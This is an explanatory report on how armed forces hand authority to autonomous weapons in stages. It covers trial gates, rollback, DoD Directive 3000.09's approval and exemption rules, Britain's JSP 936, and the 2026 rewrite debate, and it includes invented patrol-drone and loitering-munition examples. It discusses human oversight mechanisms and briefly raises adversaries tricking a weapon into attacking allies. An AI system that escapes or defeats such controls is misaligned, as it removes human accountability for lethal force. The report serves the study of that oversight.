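# Staged handover of authority to autonomous systems in military trials

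## What it means to give a machine authority, and how trials lead up to it

An autonomous military system is a machine, such as an aircraft, a boat or a missile battery, that carries out part of its task without continuous human control. Armed forces have owned such machines for decades. The Israeli Harpy drone, for instance, could find and attack enemy radars on its own from the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). Newer systems can do much more, and armed forces usually give them authority in stages. A stage is a period of trial or use with a fixed amount of authority and fixed limits. A gate is the point before each new stage at which a named person or body decides, on stated evidence, whether the system may go on. Rollback means taking authority back, temporarily or permanently.

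Authority here means permission for a system to take a given kind of action, in given conditions, without asking a human first. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) also treats autonomy as the delegation of a task to a machine, with artificial intelligence as one means of carrying it out. A machine can therefore be capable of much more than it is authorised to do. For example, the American company Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a group, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview, cited by Just Security, that an operator still makes the final decision to engage or abort. Changing the settings and procedures could probably give the same drones much more authority.

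### How authority widens

Commanders can widen a machine's authority in several separate ways, and the most basic is to give it control of more functions. In June 2025, Ukrainian forces struck airfields deep inside Russia with small quadcopters that had wide authority over their flight but little over what to attack. In this attack, known as Operation Spiderweb, operators picked the final target groups on their screens. Each drone could correct its own flight path after losing the radio link, rank targets with its camera software and detonate on impact.

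A machine's authority can also be limited by place and type of target. In its first directive on autonomous weapons, from 2012, the Department of Defense let supervised weapons select targets by themselves only to intercept sudden or massed attacks on crewed bases and crewed vehicles, and never let them select human beings. If an operator had to choose an uncrewed weapon's targets, the weapon was not allowed to choose new ones itself when communications failed.

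Time matters because permission to attack rests on facts that can change before the weapon arrives. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Under current American policy, it is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks nearby that supposedly belonged to the formation. The policy does narrow the problem, since it requires a weapon to finish its engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get further input from an operator, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains.

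The last line is who must approve. That may be a soldier at a console, a commander who sets the terms of a whole mission, or officials far from the battlefield. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version of Directive 3000.09, requires senior officials to approve certain weapons before development and again before fielding, meaning before troops get them for operational use. If a trial widens only one line at a time and something goes wrong, testers know which change to examine first.

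### Three arrangements of human control

Military writers sort the relation between operator and machine by where the human stands towards the "loop" of decision and action.

With a human in the loop, the machine recommends actions and a person approves or rejects each one. The corresponding weapon is semi-autonomous, meaning it engages only targets or specific target groups that a human operator has selected. Many guided missiles are semi-autonomous even though they steer themselves after launch, because a person has already chosen their targets.

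With a human on the loop, the machine acts while a person watches and can stop it. A weapon of this kind is called operator-supervised if the operator can step in before it does unacceptable damage.

When the human is out of the loop, the machine acts alone once someone has activated it. Under the American definition, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose its own targets and attack them after someone has switched it on, with no more input from an operator. This includes operator-supervised weapons, since they can also act unaided. People still decide where, when and why to activate the weapon, and American policy calls for this broader kind of human judgment but does not require manual control.

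These labels describe who is supposed to decide, which can differ from who decides in practice. In missile defence, an operator may have only seconds to respond to an incoming weapon. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that the operator may then respond too late, or may trust or distrust the machine blindly, so that a human is present but adds no judgment.

One system can also pass between all three arrangements during a single mission. The guidebook gives the example of a driverless truck that drives itself on clear roads. If it detects a construction crew ahead, it pulls over and signals a control room. A remote operator then steers it past the site, and the truck resumes driving itself. Testers have to examine those handovers as closely as the driving, including what happens when the truck signals and nobody answers.

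### Vehicle control and command functions

Steering, avoiding obstacles, landing and homing in on a chosen target are vehicle control functions, which govern how a single machine moves. The higher-level command functions are choosing targets, allocating forces and proposing plans.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, similarly distinguishes autonomy on a single platform from software that directs many platforms together. Ukraine's Delta, an example of such software, combines drone video, satellite data, acoustic sensors and reports from civilians. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone, and a strike by one small drone can occupy three to six people, which helps explain why armies want software to take over more of the work.

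CSIS wants the Pentagon to count software as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without an operator, even when it runs on a server and only commands the munition. There is a good argument for this, since rules that cover only the drone apply too late if a program has already picked the target. But CSIS would also include any agent whose actions can lead to destruction, which might cover a lot of ordinary staff software whose suggestions a commander actually weighs.

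Command functions are also harder to test than vehicles, which tend to fail visibly by straying, stalling or crashing. A bad plan can look exactly like a good one until people have acted on it, and stopping the system then cannot undo what they did. The Pentagon's guidebook for testing autonomous systems does not cover decision aids that do not physically act.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single model can write software, summarise intelligence reports and draft a plan of attack, whereas a drone's autopilot does one job. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the national security agencies to make these models broadly available to their staff without delay. Much of that use is likely to fall on the command side.

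### The usual order of trials

A new system normally goes from simulation to laboratory tests with real hardware, then to a test range, live exercises, operational testing and limited fielding. This order reflects a trade-off between coverage and accuracy as much as it reflects caution. Methods that cover huge numbers of situations depend on simplifying assumptions, while the most accurate tests are slow, expensive and few. Testers use the broader methods to choose situations for the more accurate tests, avoiding those the system is sure to pass or fail because they would learn little from them.

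In simulation, the software runs faster than real time in an artificial world, and the Department of Defense guidebook mentions trillions of scenarios. Testers learn roughly where performance breaks down, but not whether the artificial world is accurate.

Laboratory tests run the same software on the processor, memory and network that the vehicle will carry. On this hardware, a decision that was correct in simulation may come too late to be useful. Testers can also connect operators' consoles and see whether people trust the machine about as much as its performance justifies.

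Range trials add real weather, real sensors and mechanical wear. The test team controls what the system encounters, and a safety crew can trigger an emergency stop or take manual control. Engineers often begin with a surrogate, a well-understood aircraft that stands in for the final one. They may also add runtime assurance, a simple monitor that takes control from the complex software when a safety limit is about to be broken. They can also fly a real aircraft against simulated threats. If range results contradict the simulation, the cause is usually a wrong assumption in the model, so the team corrects it and repeats the large batches of simulated runs. All of this is developmental testing, which is done during design to find faults and check the system against its specification.

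Live exercises add other units, with their own radios, aircraft and intentions, and can reveal behaviour that no component shows alone, but they provide looser evidence. The guidebook advises planners of experiments to set "explore" objectives, with success criteria that may change along the way. This suits discovery, but almost any result can count as a success afterwards, so such an exercise is a weak reason to widen authority.

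Operational testing checks whether a system works in its mission by having ordinary users operate it in realistic conditions. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), testers measure how often a system performs its tasks correctly and how often it does something unintended. They also keep a set of test data that doesn't overlap with the training data, and they never show it to developers, so that nobody can tune the system to it. The manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), because procedures for testing them were not yet mature.

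Limited fielding shows how months of use affect the machine and the people around it. At this stage, the guidebook recommends certifying the system one task at a time, much as a human trainee earns qualifications, so officials can approve it for some tasks and not others. But the software keeps changing, sometimes weekly or even daily, so the version in service may no longer be the one they approved. One remedy is to isolate the safety-critical code, fully test every change to it, and give other changes a lighter check.

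### Ways to take authority back

Rollback comes in several sizes. From the smallest to the largest:

1. Stopping one action, as when an operator aborts an attack.
2. Switching to a more limited mode, for example by taking manual control or by going back to human approval of every action.
3. Restoring older software.
4. Grounding a fleet, so that no copy of the system operates until someone has found the fault.
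5. Withdrawing approval, after which the system has to pass a gate again.

Small interventions are quick, but each corrects only one event or one machine. Because all drones of a type share their software, a fault in one is probably a fault in every one, and an operator who keeps aborting bad attacks leaves that fault in place. Large interventions address the cause, but they take longer and deprive a unit of equipment it may need that day.

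Designers also build in fallback behaviour, which is what a system does by itself when it detects a fault or loses contact, such as circling or flying home. It has to work when no human can step in, which is also when a mistake in its design does the most harm.

It also matters who can roll back a machine's authority. Under White House policy, the power to switch off a system is meant to sit with the chain of command rather than the supplier. The White House memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". It also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially alter an AI system in military use without the government's knowledge and approval.

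### An invented patrol drone

Suppose a navy wants a drone to patrol the water around a base and, eventually, to ram hostile drones. This example and its numbers are invented.

The drone begins as software with no authority over anything real. Engineers run two million simulated patrols, and the test director will open the first gate if the drone leaves its patrol area in fewer than one run in 100,000. With a new route planner, the drone exceeds that limit in strong crosswinds. The team restores the older planner, repeats the runs and passes.

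In the laboratory, the flight computer issues steering commands almost half a second late whenever it updates its map. Engineers switch off map updates in flight, which makes the drone less capable. The head of the laboratory signs off on the second gate after 200 hours without a late command.

The drone may choose its own route on the range, in daylight, inside a box five kilometres wide. One evening the low sun blinds its camera and it sinks towards the sea. The safety pilot takes over and climbs. The range safety officer does not let the trial move to the next stage until the drone has flown 50 approaches into the sun without help.

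Six drones then join a fleet exercise, with authority to decide which boats to follow. Jamming cuts their radio links, and all six fly home as designed, but they fly at the same height and two nearly collide. The exercise director grounds all six, and the fourth gate opens only after the engineers assign them separate heights and a second jamming trial goes smoothly.

For operational testing, sailors with no link to the project run the patrols for three weeks and must approve each ramming of a practice target. An independent test agency secretly sends in a friendly drone, and two out of five sailors on the night shift approve ramming it within seconds. The agency certifies the drone being tested for patrol but not for interception, which goes back to a stricter mode in which an officer must confirm the sailor's choice.

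The navy fields the drone at one base on those terms, for six months, against uncrewed targets only. In the fourth month a supplier replaces the camera with a cheaper model, and false sightings triple. The base commander stops the flights the same day. A week later the admiral who approved the drone's use withdraws that approval, and the drones return to the range, where they fly with the new camera in daylight, inside the five-kilometre box.

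## DoD Directive 3000.09: approval before development and again before fielding

Under Directive 3000.09, senior Pentagon officials must normally approve a weapon that chooses its own targets before formal development and again before fielding. The US Department of Defense first issued the directive in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. The 2023 version still applies, pending a rewrite ordered in 2026.

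The directive requires all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to meet its rules on design and testing, and some autonomous weapons also need senior approval. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handles the policy, told reporters on the day the updated version was released that it bans no type of weapon (Breaking Defense, *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*). Readers had misunderstood the 2012 version in opposite ways. Kahn (2023) recalls in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* that Human Rights Watch called it a moratorium, while some leaders inside the department treated it as a bureaucratic barrier to building autonomous systems at all.

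### Which weapons need senior approval

Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends mostly on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and rank targets, time its shot and steer itself, as long as an operator has selected the individual target or "specific target group". The 2023 text defines that group for the first time, as a discrete set such as a particular formation of tanks or flotilla of ships, which excludes a general class such as every tank of one model. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, considers this the most significant clarification in the new text (Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*). Without it, an operator could "select" all tanks of one model in a province, and a weapon that searched for them might still count as semi-autonomous.

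A weapon's classification also depends on tactics. A missile that locks on after launch is semi-autonomous if its crew uses it so that, as far as possible, only the chosen targets are in view when its seeker switches on. The same missile fired into a crowded area could count as autonomous.

Four uses are exempt from senior approval:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode.
2. Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only equipment.
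3. Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by targeting only equipment.
4. Autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as a microwave beam that stalls an engine.

The exemptions depend on a weapon's intended use, so a weapon can lose its exemption without any change to its hardware. Commanders in the field need specific approval before they use or modify a weapon in a way that goes beyond these four uses.

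The exemptions for defence are wider than they were in 2012. As Scharre explains, the old text required people to be in the same place as a supervised weapon, where they could shut it down by hand. Now a weapon elsewhere on a network may defend a base. The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is new, and it is not restricted to sudden or massed attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as "defending" the drone. This is a serious weakness, because an escort and an attacker may carry identical weapons and differ only in how their owners describe them. Supervision limits the risk, but the definition only requires designers to give operators the ability to step in. It does not specify what the weapon should do when the supervisor's link fails.

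A flow chart, also new in 2023, turns the exemptions into four yes-or-no questions. Officials first ask whether an earlier senior approval covers the weapon or it is intended only for semi-autonomous use. They then ask whether it is a supervised defence of crewed platforms or bases, whether it is a supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles, and whether it applies only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment. If any answer is yes, the weapon goes through the ordinary procurement process. If every answer is no, it goes to senior review, and if the reviewers refuse, the department may not develop or field it.

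A programme that claims an exemption should record its reasons before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre compares this step to a box on a form. The 2012 procedure had no such step, so a weapon could move through procurement without anyone asking whether it needed a review. An exempt weapon must still go through the directive's testing, regardless of how the department buys it.

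### Who approves, and what they must verify

Three officials must all approve the weapon before formal development: the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the largest programmes, formal development starts at "Milestone B", a decision point in American procurement. For others, it starts after the preliminary design review.

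Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman must approve the system again, this time with the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment. The change of under secretary dates from 2018, when the department split one procurement office in two. This is awkward because the under secretary who oversees developmental testing leaves the panel just as the test results arrive.

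A working group supports both panels. Its members come from the offices of all three under secretaries, the general counsel, the chief digital and AI officer, the director of operational testing and the Joint Staff. It assembles the evidence and advises programmes on whether they need a review, but it does not make the decisions.

The panels must verify the following points, which the Department of Defense lists separately for each gate.

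| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force | Demonstrations have shown that the system, its interface, doctrine and training allow this |
| Time and area | The weapon is designed to finish within the intended limits, or else stop or ask | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and the planned way of using it account for this risk | No separate item |
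| Failures and interference | The design makes failures less likely and less harmful | Safety, anti-tamper and cybersecurity measures are in place, along with monitoring |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance in those conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate, and the interface shows the system's status and how to switch functions on and off |
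| AI ethics | Plans exist to follow the department's AI principles | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a legal review |

The review before development therefore judges mostly designs and promises, while the review before fielding requires demonstrations. This division makes sense for staged authority because nobody can test a weapon before it exists, but rejecting a bad concept is much cheaper before it is built.

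The criteria leave reviewers a lot of discretion. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2018 government paper that describes "appropriate" human judgment as a flexible standard, which can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. The directive also gives no error rate or number of trials. Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected, which Scharre reads as a softer requirement than the 2012 text's call for measures to "ensure" it. Minimising failure now means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering is supposed to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so any firm number has to come from that process or from the panel.

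### Limits on an approved weapon

The 2012 directive already limited how long an engagement could last, and the 2023 version added limits on area and other conditions. Scharre concludes that the department cannot field a weapon with no bounds in time or geography. The directive does not set a maximum, so a commander decides the limits, for example by allowing a weapon to search a particular valley for half an hour. If the weapon cannot stay within those limits, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Heavy jamming would block that input, so the weapon would have to stop.

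The 2023 text omits the 2012 rule about lost communications, but its definitions have much of the same effect. A weapon designed to choose new targets after losing contact has an autonomous mode, so the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons does not apply to it.

Under the directive, software changes made after operational testing require further tests. The directive uses two engineering terms here, "operating state" and "state transition matrix." An operating state is a variable or set of variables that reflects the system's status. The state transition matrix is a table showing which states can lead to which others.

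A simplified weapon might have five states: fly out, search, track, attack and break off. Each state could in principle lead to any of the other four, which makes 20 possible transitions, but the designers allow only some of them. Search may lead to track, for example, but never straight to attack. Adding a sixth state creates ten more possible transitions, one of which might provide a route to attack that skips tracking. This is why a new or revised state requires tests tailored to that state, while a change to the transition matrix may require a new operational test of the whole system. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation decides how these requirements apply.

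This method suits software whose states engineers have written down better than software that learns from data. A retrained image classifier may mistake buses for tanks even though every state and transition stays the same. A broader rule covers that case by requiring tests after any change made since initial operational testing, to confirm that critical safety features have not become worse.

A modified weapon needs a new senior review as well as retesting if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or likely countermeasures differ so substantially from those of the approved version that it falls outside the original approval. Senior officials must then approve the new version before development and again before fielding. Scharre calls this requirement a particularly consequential addition. Kahn notes that the review also applies to older weapons that gain autonomous functions, even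 if troops have used the original for years.

The directive leaves "substantially" undefined. It also requires the new review for modified weapons, so an unmodified weapon that encounters new enemy decoys would not clearly need one. To catch such cases, the service that owns the weapon must monitor it for changes in design or surroundings that require more testing. Before fielding, the panel must verify that someone will also monitor changes in the data the weapon receives and in how troops use it.

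The US Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the manual for operational testing of such systems, requires programme managers to set criteria in advance for when a fielded system needs new tests. Testers must also make it possible to promptly detect data drift, where inputs in the field no longer resemble those the software learned from.

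### Taking authority back

The directive provides for rollback at two levels. At the operator's level, the weapon's interface must show what the system is doing and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An operator who can disable automatic target selection but keep navigation can move the weapon to a more limited mode without losing it. This rule does not require a radio link to every weapon in flight, however. Once a munition without a link is launched, the only remaining safeguard is its own rule for ending the engagement.

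The directive requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms on new input data. Before fielding, the panel must also see proof that they can do so fast enough to correct unintended behaviour in time. This is an unusually good requirement because it makes the ability to fix a weapon part of the evidence for fielding it, but the text sets no deadline, and a hurried repair can introduce new faults. The US Department of Defense manual adds a safer option by directing testers to support ways of returning to earlier software or safer modes.

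The directive has no procedure for withdrawing an approval. It names no official who must do so and no event that would trigger it, and approvals do not expire. A commander could presumably still ground a weapon, and the department's leaders could order it out of service through the ordinary chain of command. But they would have to decide to act, whereas a renewal date would require the weapon's supporters to present new evidence.

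### What falls outside the gates

The directive's definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments. Horowitz said in 2023 that the directive does not cover science and technology work, which Breaking Defense describes as including laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments. The directive's text is slightly broader, since its design and testing rules apply to weapons under test. Still, a service can let an experimental weapon choose and attack targets on a range before any of the senior officials has approved it.

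This is justified because experiments provide the evidence needed for approval. But an experiment could gradually turn into ordinary use, so the definition of fielding includes operational use even when the weapon is officially a prototype.

The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, along with unarmed vehicles, cyber tools and mines. Planning software that recommends a list of targets can therefore influence an attack without either approval. The Department of Defense recommends in its testing guidebook that the directive's principles be applied to all autonomous systems as good practice, but this recommendation gives no one the power to stop a programme. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive binds only the Defense Department, so it does not cover the CIA, the police or border control.

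In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for a covered weapon at the request of any one of the four officials who serve on the review panels. In 2012, all the approving officials had to make the request together, according to Scharre. The waiver does not extend to the directive's testing rules, but it has no time limit and does not require the review to be held later. A law for the 2026 fiscal year requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver, the Congressional Research Service reports.

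Human Rights Watch (2023) judged the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. It is a weak limit on what the United States may build, since officials can approve anything lawful that meets flexible criteria. It is stronger as a staging procedure, although a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review.

### An invented loitering munition

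A loitering munition is a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. In a hypothetical example, the US Army wants one to attack air-defence radars. A soldier sets a search area six kilometres wide and a time limit of 40 minutes. The munition has no radio link after launch. It detects radar signals, selects a target and dives into it without human approval.

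The programme office starts with the flow chart. No earlier approval covers the munition. It isn't semi-autonomous, because the soldier has selected a class of targets, "air-defence radars", rather than a particular group. It does not defend a crewed base or vehicle against an incoming attack. Someone suggests calling it an escort for supply drones, but that exemption requires a supervisor, and nobody can supervise a munition without a link. The exemption for non-lethal force doesn't apply because the munition has a warhead. Since it meets none of the exemptions, it needs senior review.

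The officials for policy and for research and engineering and the Vice Chairman examine the design. They ask how the munition will stay inside its assigned area if it loses satellite navigation. The designers add a rule that the munition must end its search and ditch if that happens, and the panel approves formal development.

In 120 test flights, three munitions follow a signal across the boundary. Engineers correct the software and repeat the flights. They also show that they can retrain the software against a new decoy and reload it within 30 hours. For the second approval, the official for acquisition replaces the official for research and engineering, and the three officials approve fielding against radars in open country.

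A year later the Army wants the munition to attack rocket launchers. These give off no radar signal, so the new version needs a camera and image-recognition software, and from above a launcher can look like a civilian lorry. The office goes through the flow chart again. The old approval no longer covers the weapon, because both the targets and the algorithms differ substantially, and the answers to the other three questions are still no. The new version therefore needs its own approvals before development and before fielding. It also has a new operating state, in which it checks the camera image before attacking, so the director of operational testing orders a test of the whole system. The radar version stays in service throughout.

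The Army could move faster by adding a radio link, removing the autonomous mode and having a soldier select each launcher on a screen. The munition would then be semi-autonomous and exempt from senior approval. This exemption is a useful incentive to give weapons less authority. The Army could also take the autonomous version to an exercise without senior approval, since an exercise is not fielding.

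If the enemy moved its radars to a slightly different frequency, the programme office would probably decide that the old approval still applied and retest only the software. It could ask the working group for advice but would not have to.

### Britain's JSP 936

Britain sorts AI projects by risk instead of by type of weapon. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, sets the rules. As well as weapons, they cover software that develops courses of action, allocates tasks or plans logistics, language models in human resources, and research at every level of maturity. They exclude ordinary office tools when the material those tools produce carries little risk.

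Each use of AI gets an ethical risk rating that combines how bad the harm could be with how likely it is. The rating determines who must approve the project:

| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under-Secretary, a top civil servant, or exceptionally ministers |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the joint committee on requirements or the committee that approves investments |
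| Moderate or minor | The major branch of the ministry that runs the project, which may delegate the decision |

AI that produces physical force and novel or contentious uses of AI get special attention. If someone at the top of the ministry must own the risk, the project must also go to the ministry's AI policy unit. The invented munition would therefore attract scrutiny in Britain too, but its risk rating would determine whether a minister, an official or a committee approved it. Teams must repeat the assessment when material changes affect the overall risk, so a new target set would probably require another one.

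The British approach has a clear advantage for command software, which can do great harm without being a weapon. Its weak point is the rating, which measures the risk that remains if all safeguards are in place and work as intended. A team that overestimates its safeguards can therefore send its project to a lower level for approval. Outsiders cannot easily check the scoring, because the risk assessment toolkit is in a second part of JSP 936 that is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for British defence AI teams. The American exemptions are cruder, but anyone can read them and dispute whether a weapon fits.

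JSP 936 also makes named people responsible after approval. Each major branch must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and UK Defence Journal reported that all had done so by 2025. When a system moves from development to use, the officer on the receiving side must understand and accept its risk. Each branch's board must also send the Second Permanent Under-Secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, which gives senior officials a regular chance to reconsider. In its cover note, though, the UK Ministry of Defence describes much of JSP 936 as an aim, since many supporting tools were still in development.

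The British rules are stricter than the American directive about withdrawing a system from use. If an operational system behaves outside acceptable bounds, its users must take it out of service until the appropriate level has reviewed it. JSP 936 does not specify who gives the order, which could cause delays in an emergency. But if the hypothetical munition dived at a civilian lorry, British forces would have to stop using it and justify returning it to service. Under the American directive, the same event should lead to more tests and perhaps new software, but the munition's fielding approval would remain valid.

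## How the directive has been applied, and the 2026 order to rewrite it

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised Directive 3000.09 by early December 2026, although President Trump's deadline for one passed around 3 September. The 2023 text is the latest public version, and the rewrite's effect on the two approvals, the testing rules and the waiver is unknown. Some of the new policy may stay secret, because Trump ordered a classified annex to the memorandum that set the deadline. Officials have disclosed little about how they use the existing version, so it is hard to judge what a rewrite should fix.

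### What the Pentagon has disclosed

In 2019, when the directive was almost seven years old, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* said in June 2026 that the Pentagon had disclosed little about how it applies the directive or about specific weapons under review. Outsiders cannot tell whether the senior officials have ever approved a weapon, rejected one or sent one back for changes.

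The Replicator programme was the most obvious occasion for that to change. Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced it in August 2023 to field thousands of cheap uncrewed systems within about two years. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, reported that it could force a decision on which weapons may choose their own targets. This was reasonable, since a unit with hundreds of drones and a handful of operators has a strong motive to let software pick targets. But the department does not seem to have named any Replicator weapon that went through the review. It could also have fielded thousands of systems without needing the review, by buying unarmed drones and munitions whose operators select each target.

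Replicator's work later passed to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new Pentagon body attached to Special Operations Command. The group has been no more open about reviews than Replicator was.

Congress is entitled to more information than the public. A 2024 law requires reports to the defence committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, reproduced in AGORA's public database of AI laws, later extended those reports to cover legal reviews. So the committees may already know whether the 2019 statement still holds.

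### Why no weapon had needed the review

One explanation is that the review deterred programmes or changed their designs. Kahn recalled that some leaders saw the directive as a barrier, and a programme office that wants to avoid two rounds of senior approval can have an operator select every target. If this happened often, the directive had a large effect on American weapons without any official refusing one.

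The less flattering explanation is that exemptions and generous labels kept systems out of the process. Before 2023, programmes could apply such a label without recording why, and secrecy kept outsiders from checking it. The wider exemptions of 2023 may have made this worse. The researcher Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the exemption for weapons defending uncrewed vehicles had made it easier to develop an armed robot dog.

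That exemption cannot explain the 2019 statement, which came four years earlier. A simpler explanation may be enough for the early years. Older air-defence weapons already fitted the exemption for supervised defence, and few new weapons could choose targets well enough for anyone to propose fielding them. There is too little evidence to say which explanation fits the years since 2023.

The department probably has the evidence to settle whether the review shaped designs or programmes avoided it. Its files should include programmes' reasons for claiming exemptions, and its working group knows which programmes have asked for advice. If many programmes dropped an autonomous mode after getting that advice, the review was shaping designs. If the exemptions are mostly for weapons that roam widely under nominal supervision, programmes were avoiding the review.

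Loosening the review in the rewritten directive could bring useful weapons to troops sooner if the review has discouraged them, but it would save almost no time if programmes easily avoid the review, because something else was slowing those programmes down.

### The January strategy and the June memorandum

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth began the year's changes with an AI strategy on 9 January. He ordered that companies selling AI models to the department accept "any lawful use" of them, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Liang reads the order as a sign that the department would reconsider its own earlier restraints too. The order also led to a dispute with the AI company Anthropic in February and March.

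On 5 June, in White House memorandum NSPM-11, Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to issue an updated directive and required a review of it every year. The review is meant to keep the policy current as AI systems change quickly. It covers only the directive, so nobody would have to re-examine weapons that were already approved.

Trump did not specify how the two approvals should change. He told agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to test AI systems rigorously and hold commanders accountable for how they use them. The Pentagon could keep both approvals and shorten the paperwork, or drop one approval, and claim in either case to be following the memorandum. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the document as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. The memorandum's tone supports this interpretation, and it replaced a Biden-era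 memorandum on the same subject, but much depends on how the Pentagon defines an unnecessary barrier.

Trump gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security, a month longer than he gave Hegseth to rewrite the directive. If everyone had kept to the schedule, Hegseth would have finished the directive's testing rules before the agencies had settled how to test. The delay could therefore improve the directive if he uses the time to adopt those methods.

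### The arguments over speed

Supporters of faster approval mainly point to what adversaries are doing. In the memorandum, Trump blames previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and warns that competitors kept building and using autonomous systems "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". In this view, slow approval also leads to deaths, because American troops go without a weapon the enemy already has.

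Hegseth also makes an argument about cost. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports that Hegseth compares cheap, mass-produced drones to the English longbow at Agincourt in 1415, where a smaller army beat a larger one in expensive armour. If a drone costs a small fraction of the vehicle it destroys, the side that can field drones quickly and in bulk can exhaust the other's budget.

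Low cost is a weak reason to relax the senior review, however, because the officials approve a type of weapon, and one approval can cover ten thousand copies. The speed of change is a much better reason. If an enemy introduces new decoys every month and engineers rewrite the targeting software in response, each substantial change to the algorithms could require two more senior approvals. Troops might then be left with software that the enemy has already learned to fool. The Pentagon could address this without abandoning the review, for instance by approving a defined range of software changes in advance and sending only changes outside it back to the officials.

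Drones also put pressure on defenders. In November, Hegseth issued guidance meant to shorten approvals for buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Many such weapons would already be exempt from senior review as supervised defences, so the delays in fielding them probably come mostly from other approvals.

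The clearest case against haste is a 12 June letter to Hegseth from Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine combat veteran. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire or to civilian deaths in countries that host American forces. The host government might then restrict American access to its bases or airspace. An adversary who understood this could try to cause such an incident by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly.

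This last step makes the argument stronger than a general warning about accidents, because the United States might lose an airfield if an adversary just tricked the weapon once into attacking an ally. The damage would extend well beyond the programme that saved time on testing. Gallego cites no case of this happening, but in one of the letter's six questions he asks if the department has assessed whether adversaries would try it. He also asks whether allies are briefed when autonomous weapons are in or crossing their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. Hegseth's answers were due by 26 June.

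Gallego's warning is a stronger argument for testing weapons against deception than for keeping three senior signatures at each approval. Removing a signature would probably add little risk from deception if the remaining officials still saw the test results, but cutting the tests would directly increase that risk.

### The bills in Congress

A directive is the department's own policy, so the department can rewrite it. Two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, proposed putting the review into law instead. Their *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026), introduced on 8 June, copies much of the 2023 directive, including its tests for new operating states and its requirement that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly, but changes who approves a weapon and how long the approval lasts.

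| | 2023 directive | Coons-Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| When the first review happens | Before formal development | Before prototyping or formal development |
| Who approves at that point | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman | The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering |
| Who approves fielding | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the Vice Chairman | The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, after consulting the Vice Chairman |
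| How long approval lasts | No expiry date | Three years |
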